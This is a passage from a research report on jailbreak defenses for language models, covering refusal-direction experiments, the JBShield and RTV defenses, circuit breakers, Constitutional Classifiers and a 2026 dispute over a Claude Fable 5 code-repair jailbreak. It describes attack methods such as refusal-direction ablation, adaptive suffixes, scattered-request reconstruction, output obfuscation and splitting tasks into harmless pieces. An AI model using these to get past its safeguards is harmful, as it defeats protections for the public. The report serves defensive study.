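Repeating pretraining on the same data had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as switching to different data. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run, but only 2% of the time on a model from the same run. The automated judge missed many refusals, but models from the same run also agreed more closely when humans labeled the responses of four models. The main uncertainty is whether much larger models would behave the same way.

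Despite these results, different runs may still refuse in a similar way. Chang and colleagues computed a refusal direction in 12 of the models, as the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The directions from different runs were almost at right angles. Removing a model's own direction made it comply with most plain harmful requests, while removing another run's direction did nothing. But after a rotation fitted to match the two models' activations on the same instructions, removing the other run's direction had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. When the rotation was fitted on mismatched instructions, the figure was 4%.

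They then tested whether this direction helps explain why different jailbreaks work on different runs. For each prompt, they recorded how far the activations of model O lay along its refusal direction and set model M to the equivalent value along its own. If r is the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities, M′ is the edited model and M₂ is a second model from M's pretraining run, the share of the gap that the edit closes is

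[r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, M₂) − r(M, O)].

The result was 48%. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts moved M further from O instead. So about half of the difference between runs is caused by where each prompt falls along one direction, and that position varies from run to run.

The class "attacks that work by weakening refusal" therefore seems to exist in all of these models, but its members differ from model to model. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should expect to find the direction again but should retest which attacks belong to the class.

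### Defenses that act on activations

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, built a defense from two directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction separates disguised requests from plain harmful ones. For a new prompt, JBShield computes a score for each direction, s_toxic and s_jailbreak, and flags the prompt if

s_toxic ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak ≥ T_jailbreak,

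where each T is a threshold. It then strengthens the toxic direction in the flagged prompt's activations and weakens the jailbreak one, so that the model gives a safe answer. Because it steers only flagged prompts, it avoids pushing every harmless message toward refusal.

JBShield cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 61% to 2% across five models, but this result gives little evidence of how well it would transfer to new attacks. Derya and Sunar (2026) report in *Revisiting JBShield* that the defense uses a separate jailbreak direction for each attack family, computed from 30 examples of that family. It also relies on the defender knowing which family an incoming attack belongs to, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

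The rule also has a weak point, since an attack escapes if either score is too low. Derya and Sunar designed an adaptive attack that both lowers the toxic score and weakens refusal. JBShield had reported 0% success for adaptive suffix attacks on Llama-3-8B. On the same model, their search found suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and up to 47 of those suffixes (53.4%) succeeded. Recomputing the directions with 10 to 50 examples didn't help, and success stayed between 44% and 64%. When the researchers let JBShield steer the model as well, the highest success rate in the main tests was 30.7%.

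Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), needs no jailbreak examples. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and plain harmful ones, using the same kind of distance as AdaptiveGuard. Every attack family is therefore held out. These are some of the detection results on Llama-3-8B, with RTV set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts:

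| Attack | JBShield, 30 examples per family | RTV, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the internet | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Suffixes adapted to JBShield | About 0% | 100% |

JBShield averaged 95% and RTV 90% over the nine standard attacks in the full comparison. Working without examples lowers RTV's score only a little on most attacks, but a lot on AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce readable prose. RTV's perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu call for some caution, because it flags unusual prompts and might also flag harmless messages in those forms. The harmless test prompts also came from a curated collection of instructions, the kind that made MTK's false positive rate look too low.

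Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation as the one against JBShield. They explain that weakening refusal moves the activations away from where harmless prompts lie, so the attacker's two aims conflict. This is encouraging, but they tested only suffix searches on one model. An attacker could switch to a method like PAIR, which RTV misses 42% of the time even when the attack isn't adapted to it.

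**Circuit breakers**, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the model itself. *JPU* (2026) describes them as rerouting harmful activations inside the model instead of filtering its output. Harmful activations define the class, whatever attack caused them, so the defense could in principle stop attacks of any form.

How well circuit breakers work still depends on the form of the attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that in the original tests, unseen single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated multi-turn attacks using Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less than against the undefended model. Single-message and multi-turn attacks therefore look like separate classes for circuit breakers, even though both end with the model writing harmful text.

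Derya and Sunar also cite a test by Schwinn and Geisler in which an adaptive attack succeeded every time against both released circuit-breaker models. The attack sets the model's input vectors directly, which users of open models can do but someone typing text to a hosted chatbot can't.

Estimates of how circuit breakers affect ordinary performance vary. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.76 points higher than the original model on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality. A version retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 points lower than the original. The loss is more plausible than the gain, since safety training usually lowers quality a little, but neither figure is a false positive rate.

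### What a defender needs

A defender first needs access to the model's activations. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads an open model. A company that uses someone else's model through a public interface normally doesn't. It could study an open model as a substitute, but this is risky because Chang and colleagues found that even two models trained on the same data can fail on different jailbreaks.

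Computing a jailbreak vector also requires examples of the attack, paired with the same requests in plain form. This is easy for a fixed template, because the developer can insert as many requests as needed. It is harder for PAIR, whose prompts may have little in common. The developer also needs to know which attempts succeeded, because a failed attack may not produce the change the vector is meant to capture. RTV and circuit breakers do not require attack examples, but the developer still needs some attacks to find out what these methods miss.

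With this access, a developer could run the test missing from these studies. They would compute a vector from one attack family and subtract it while the model processes prompts from every other family. They would do the same with harmless prompts in the same formats, such as ordinary role-plays and Base64 messages. If subtracting the vector stopped the other attacks without blocking many of the harmless prompts, the developer could treat those families as one class for that model. If it blocked both, it would only have made the model refuse more often.

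## Grouping by harm: Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can define an attack class by the prohibited content it seeks. A jailbreak can take almost any form, but one meant to get help making a chemical weapon succeeds only if the model eventually gives that help. In the notation τ(P), the developer lists the harmful requests P and allows any disguise τ. The developer has to specify exactly what content is prohibited and recognize it in whatever form it appears, but doesn't have to work out why an attack succeeded or what it did to the model's activations.

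Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers on this idea. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues had tried the more direct method of fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but the training did not generalize reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

### From written rules to classifiers

The January 2025 system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about allowed and prohibited content. The version for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing certain internationally controlled chemicals. It allows high-school chemistry and explanations of common medicines. The classifiers are also meant to let through many harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to run a phishing scam, which keeps the class narrow.

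Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests covering all the rules, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. They varied these examples without changing the meaning, by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.
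3. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs, and added ordinary harmless text to both training sets.
4. They chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives.

The output classifier gives a score s_t after each token t, which estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so the highest score so far is what matters. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, so the researchers phased it in:

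p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max over i ≤ t of s_i,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Training data based on the rules about allowed content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to separate prohibited requests from similar harmless ones. Classifiers that can't do this need a higher threshold to avoid false positives, which lets more attacks through.

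### Measuring universal jailbreaks

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave red-teamers ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that succeeded on all ten. For each question, they collected answers from a model without safeguards and had a language model turn these into a rubric of key information. A jailbreak succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half the average of the unrestricted answers.

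Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. In their simple model, a person completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best red-teamer's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, which gives an average 77% chance of completing each step (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). For a process with 50 steps, the chance of finishing is about 36,000 times lower than with an unrestricted model, since (0.95/0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000. This isn't a realistic estimate, because real steps aren't independent and people can recover from mistakes.

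About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so it was far too strict to deploy.

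Many of the best reports exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it seemed harmless, and others produced answers so long that they matched rubric items by length alone. The rubric did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on. When the attack class is defined by harm, this is also a problem with the definition, because it is unclear whether these answers belong to the class.

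### Results on unfamiliar disguises

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it on about 10,000 generated jailbreaks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions. The attack success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

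False positives were much more common on questions close to the prohibited subject. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general-knowledge benchmark but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the mistakes were due to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

The test included 5,681 jailbreaks built with techniques and transformations that the researchers had left out of the training data. The output classifiers did even better on these than on jailbreaks built with methods from the training data. Sharma and colleagues point out that a new way of disguising a request may not produce a new kind of answer, so the answers may still have resembled those in the output classifiers' training data. The more unusual attacks also tended to make the model's answers worse, which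 may have made those answers look more suspicious.

This is good evidence that a defense based on harm can transfer across disguises. The test was slightly easier than it should have been, because the researchers also used their jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds. This probably made little difference, since they had only two thresholds to adjust and firm limits on false positives.

A bigger limitation is that the generated jailbreaks couldn't adapt. In February 2025, Sharma and colleagues let the public attack a demonstration version for a week, and 339 people tried. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal. They had help that real attackers would lack, an automated grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

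### Checking the request and answer together

In further testing, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that still worked. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which introduces the successor system. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. An output obfuscation attack has the model disguise its answer, for example by using harmless words for technical terms.

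The input classifier could miss the scattered pieces, and the output classifier could miss the disguised answer because the answer alone didn't show what the words stood for. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and answer together as the model writes. It can use the request to interpret the substituted words, and it can often recognize scattered pieces once the model starts assembling them.

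These disguises also made the model less capable. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. But developers shouldn't count on this loss of capability as protection. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

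The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers moved to a two-stage design. A classifier that uses less compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on activations the model has already computed. For a typical open model, such a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. To keep one odd token from triggering an alarm, the researchers average the probe's scores over neighboring tokens. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the final score is

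z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Combining the two works better than using either alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks they had never used to train the classifiers. Holding out red-teamers, like splitting by date, avoids having to define the attack families.

They also paid red-teamers to attack each design. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives. It shows each design's compute relative to that of the earlier pair of classifiers.

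| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per query as the original pair. However, the counts are so small that if the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even this calculation treats the queries as independent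 and ignores changes in the questions, prizes and protected models.

The savings in computing are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% measured in January 2025 to 0.05%. The drop would be about 32% if measured against the researchers' later version of the older design, which refused only 0.073% of traffic.

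Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find some for the two-stage version without the probe.

### Disguises within a class based on harm

Reconstruction and output obfuscation are both ways of disguising content. The successful strategies in the public demonstration were similar: ciphers, role-play, innocent substitutes for harmful words, and prompt injection. Anthropic defined its attack class by harm, but its researchers described the defense's failures by how the attacks transformed content.

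The training also relied on transformations from the beginning, and the classifiers generally became more robust as Sharma and colleagues used more kinds of them in the training data. They also instructed the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher is used for. Because this rule is based purely on form, it covers ciphers that the classifier can't read, but it also blocks harmless puzzles and language games.

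The harm category determines what the classifier should block, and the transformations determine whether it can recognize that content. A classifier built using only harm categories could have excellent rules and still miss most encoded requests.

### Monitoring across requests

An attacker can make as many attempts as they want against a classifier that checks one exchange at a time. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) that the UK AI Security Institute's automated search had found universal jailbreaks against such classifiers. They recommended also monitoring for patterns across many requests.

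This helps because failed attempts leave a record. Suppose a system wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's messages. Someone who sends 1,000 messages will get 0.5 false flags on average, and if the flags are independent, only about one such user in 5,800 will get five or more. An attacker who tries many variations could easily get more than five. Sharma and colleagues suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and updating the classifiers if the investigation uncovers a weakness.

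For chemists, false positives are common and correlated. At the 26% rate on difficult chemistry questions, a chemist who asked 20 of them would be flagged about five times. A human reviewer could probably tell a chemist from an attacker, but the review would take time and involve reading private conversations.

Monitoring also does little against someone who copies a finished jailbreak, since the jailbreak may work without triggering any flags. Monitoring would be most useful for catching the person who develops the jailbreak, unless they spread their attempts over many accounts.

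### Does harm or attack family explain more?

If harm categories are good classes, attacks seeking the same kind of content should have similar success rates regardless of technique. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested this on three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

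Besides PAIR, Franco used three other attack families. In TAP, a language model develops a branching set of prompts and drops the weak ones. PAP makes one persuasive version of the request. H4RM3L applies fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. The fixed disguises succeeded only 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, while TAP succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively.

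For one model, let y(f, c) be the success rate of family f in category c. The total variation, Σ (y(f, c) − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall average, divides exactly into a part due to the family averages, a part due to the category averages, and a remainder due to particular combinations. These shares are calculated from Franco's published rates, with equal weight for every category:

| Model | Families compared | Due to family | Due to harm category | Due to the combination |
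|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | TAP, PAP | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | TAP, PAP | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Fable 5.1 | TAP, PAP | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| Opus 4.8 | TAP, PAP, H4RM3L | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Fable 5 | TAP, PAP, H4RM3L | 57% | 15% | 28% |

Neither grouping is always better. Adding H4RM3L makes the attack family more important, mainly because its success rates are close to zero in every category. On Fable 5.1, persuasion worked nearly as well as TAP, so the harm category helps a great deal in predicting the success rate and the attack family hardly helps at all. This may be partly because Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1.

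The attack success rate for a broad harm category can also hide large differences within it. On Fable 5.1, TAP and PAP together succeeded 9.5% of the time in the category covering advice and decisions, but 45.6% of the time on the requests in that category about psychological manipulation.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 gives a better idea of how a fix based on harm might work:

| Attack family | Cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 | Cybersecurity, Fable 5 | Ethical and social harms, Opus 4.8 | Ethical and social harms, Fable 5 |
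|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| PAIR | 18.5% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| PAP | 7.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

In cybersecurity, success fell by at least 95% for all three families. For ethical and social harms, such as hate speech, it fell only for persuasion. Apart from that drop for persuasion, we would expect this pattern from a fix that covers one harm and works against many techniques. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, discussed in the next section, are a plausible explanation. However, the models differ in other ways, and TAP's success on criminal and economic requests also fell, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

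Some of Fable 5's advantage also comes from not answering. It returned text for only 56% of TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded about 10% of the time on both models. Empty responses matter less to a developer who only wants to stop harmful answers, but an empty response to a harmless request is a false positive, and Franco tested only harmful requests.

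### How the leading models compared

Timm and colleagues, whose random and hand-built attacks appeared earlier in this report, also compared models by type of harm. Their AI Security Leaderboard for the research organization FAR.AI covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each domain has 72 prohibited requests, and the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applies to each domain separately.

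*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search in July 2026 cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the paper gives a statistical lower bound of about $14,000 for those models. Finding none in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost.

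The results support treating harm domains as separate classes, because whatever protected biology didn't protect the other four domains. The expert's hand-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, the number stayed about the same or rose.

On Grok and Gemini, random attacks did well in the same domains as the expert's attacks. The correlation across the ten combinations of model and domain was 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same ranking. A developer could therefore use random search, which takes few resources, to find which domains need work, but not how badly a skilled attacker could exploit them.

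The automated judge missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified in a validation sample, so the biology count may be too low. This is unlikely to explain a drop from ten to zero, since the same judge scored both models.

### What the written rules leave out

A defense based on harm protects only against the harms on its list. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said that the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests its safeguards covered, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who saw only one of these results might conclude that the whole model is secure, or that its safeguards are useless.

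Dual-use subjects make it hard to decide what belongs on the list. Timm and colleagues wanted requests that would be harmful even without any stated intent. "How do I get a gun to shoot a crowd?" doesn't qualify, because it is an ordinary question without "to shoot a crowd." Two experts reviewed each technical request, and they disagreed more often about chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures overlap with industrial and safety work. If specialists can't agree on the boundary, a classifier won't learn it from more training data.

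An attacker can exploit this by splitting a project into questions that are each acceptable, as some of Sharma and colleagues' red-teamers tried to do. An exchange classifier can compare an answer with its request, but it may have nothing to flag if every exchange is harmless by itself. The rules would have to cover sets of requests, because the harm comes from the combination. Blocking every possible component would prohibit a lot of ordinary science.

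A new type of harm also needs new rules, but these are easier to produce than a collection of new jailbreaks, because the developer can write them and generate training data before anyone has attacked the model. Existing safety training isn't a good substitute. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers by starting from a model without safety training than from one with it, probably because the safety-trained model had learned a different definition of harm. For example, it might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, when the rules prohibited only those connected with chemical weapons.

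## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

Rules about harmful content are hard to apply when an answer would help both attackers and defenders. In June 2026, a dispute over such a case took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Much of the disagreement was about how broad a class of attacks one reported technique represented.

### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

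Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, to review their report, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

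*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House learned of the technique partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who had a script checking his access every minute, lost it at 9:59 p.m.

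About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could review code in a similar way and that the order mainly hurt defenders. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behavior described in Amazon's report.

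### Two descriptions of one technique

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, compares the administration's and Anthropic's accounts. The administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner," but that description doesn't specify how many tasks the technique worked on or how much it would help an attacker. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company added that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

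The government has not explained its reasoning in detail. The order would make most sense if officials thought the technique could also expose flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic judged the technique by the flaws it had actually exposed, which were minor. The two sides could therefore have agreed on every result in Amazon's report and still disagreed about how dangerous the technique was.

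Anthropic later tested how much those results would help an attacker. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the examples in the report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding flaws that are already known or deliberately planted doesn't show whether Fable 5 would also find difficult, unknown ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it didn't describe any tests on harder code.

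Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. Defenders repair code and test the repairs every day, and she called this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. Whether it counts as a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic intended the model to refuse. Under the four categories Anthropic published after the dispute, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities is benign, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is low-risk dual use, and developing exploits is high-risk dual use. A single request to repair code can involve all three, since the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

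Accounts also differ on who jailbroke the model. Anthropic's mentions only Amazon, while CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had done it too. Kahn cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom an official said the administration saw as a "radical Democrat," might have helped provoke the controls.

### What the patch figures cover

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This is a result for the sample S in the grouping test set out at the start of this report. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts or the success rates on held-out variants and on attacks outside the class.

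Even for the described technique, the remaining 1% could matter to someone who repeats it. If the published rate held for 300 files submitted separately, up to three would get past the classifier on average. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This suggests that it covers more than the exact wording in the report, but not that it covers the right variants. It could block many ordinary repair requests and still miss a less familiar request that exposes the same flaws. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from blocking more requests overall.

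A better classifier can't eliminate all false positives. If an attacker and a defender submit the same file with the same request, a classifier that sees only the conversation has to treat them alike. Blocking 99% of these requests from attackers means blocking 99% from defenders too. This supports Moussouris's claim that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defense. Anthropic can block fewer defenders by giving verified ones more access, and it states in its published categories that it expects to block high-risk work only until it has better controls of this kind.

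The patch's value also depends on what happens to blocked requests, which Fable 5 passes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker can still get roughly what Amazon's researchers got unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The patch is most useful for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. None of the flaws that Anthropic compared were of that kind, so the patch's value depends almost entirely on transfer.

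A convincing test of transfer would need several held-out sets:

| Requests to test | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Other ordinary coding tasks that require finding a flaw | Whether the classifier learned the behavior or just the request for repairs |
| Types of flaw and programming languages left out of its training | Whether it depends on familiar code |
| Long tasks in which the model works on code by itself | Whether the fix extends beyond short exchanges |
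| Flaws that weaker models can't find | Whether it blocks the most dangerous help |
| Similar requests with no security purpose | How much of the protection comes from blocking harmless work |

Anthropic would have to run all of these against the old and new classifiers at the same false positive rate, and add some adaptive attacks.

The outside evidence doesn't fill this gap. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but they were judging the safeguards as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes searches that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July but weren't designed to find narrow ones.

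Anthropic has reported results for another safeguard that are much easier to interpret than a block rate alone, because they include a fixed false positive rate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation after it responded. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method finds misuse after the answer instead of preventing it, and the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong.

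### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 relied on a distinction between three kinds of jailbreak, which depends on what the classifiers block. The classifiers are meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

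| Kind of jailbreak | What it gets from the model |
|---|---|
| Minor | Help inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous help |
| Narrow harmful | A specific harmful behavior |
| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviors |

Because of the safety margin, a technique that gets past the edge of the classifier may reach only requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by June 30 in this minor category. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because exploit development is in the high-risk category. Anthropic called the demonstration minor mostly because weaker models could do the same thing.

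The three kinds of jailbreak combine two measurements. "Minor" describes how harmful the help is, while "narrow" and "universal" describe how many harmful behaviors the technique unblocks. A technique that worked on thousands of benign repair requests would be very broad but still minor. It could become a serious jailbreak with no change in wording if one of those requests exposed a dangerous flaw.

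Developers can also move the edge of the margin. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described updates that made the biology classifier block many fewer benign requests than at launch. After a change like this, some inputs that used to count as minor jailbreaks become ordinary permitted requests. Comparing jailbreak counts from before and after the change would then be misleading, because the definition of a jailbreak also changed.

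### The draft severity scale

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A score of 4 means expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
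- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, and one that works across several types of vulnerability scores higher. Breadth therefore measures universality, not the width of an attack class. It does not determine how easy a jailbreak is to fix or how many variants it has.

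If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad it is. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique would probably get that rating. But if it also found serious flaws that other tools missed, it would score high on capability gain and probably on breadth, since people can ask for repairs to almost any code. It would also score high on discoverability because the press has described it. The scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute, but it would have directed attention to the main missing evidence, which is how the technique performs on difficult flaws.

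The total sets the minimum severity level. Reviewers can raise the level if an output is particularly dangerous or if a jailbreak has no near-term mitigation. The second reason lets them consider how hard a jailbreak is to fix, but only as a matter of judgment.

CNAS proposed its own four axes shortly before Anthropic published its draft. They overlap as follows:

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
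|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in single messages, conversations or long agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

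CNAS's universality can span unrelated domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Anthropic's breadth covers only cyber tasks. Depth is the more useful addition for planning a fix. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-message jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agentic work over many turns. A fix can also work at one depth and fail at another. Circuit breakers stopped most single-message attacks but few multi-turn ones, a difference that combining depth with breadth would hide.

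Breadth can also mean the number of models affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty program for AI, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F),

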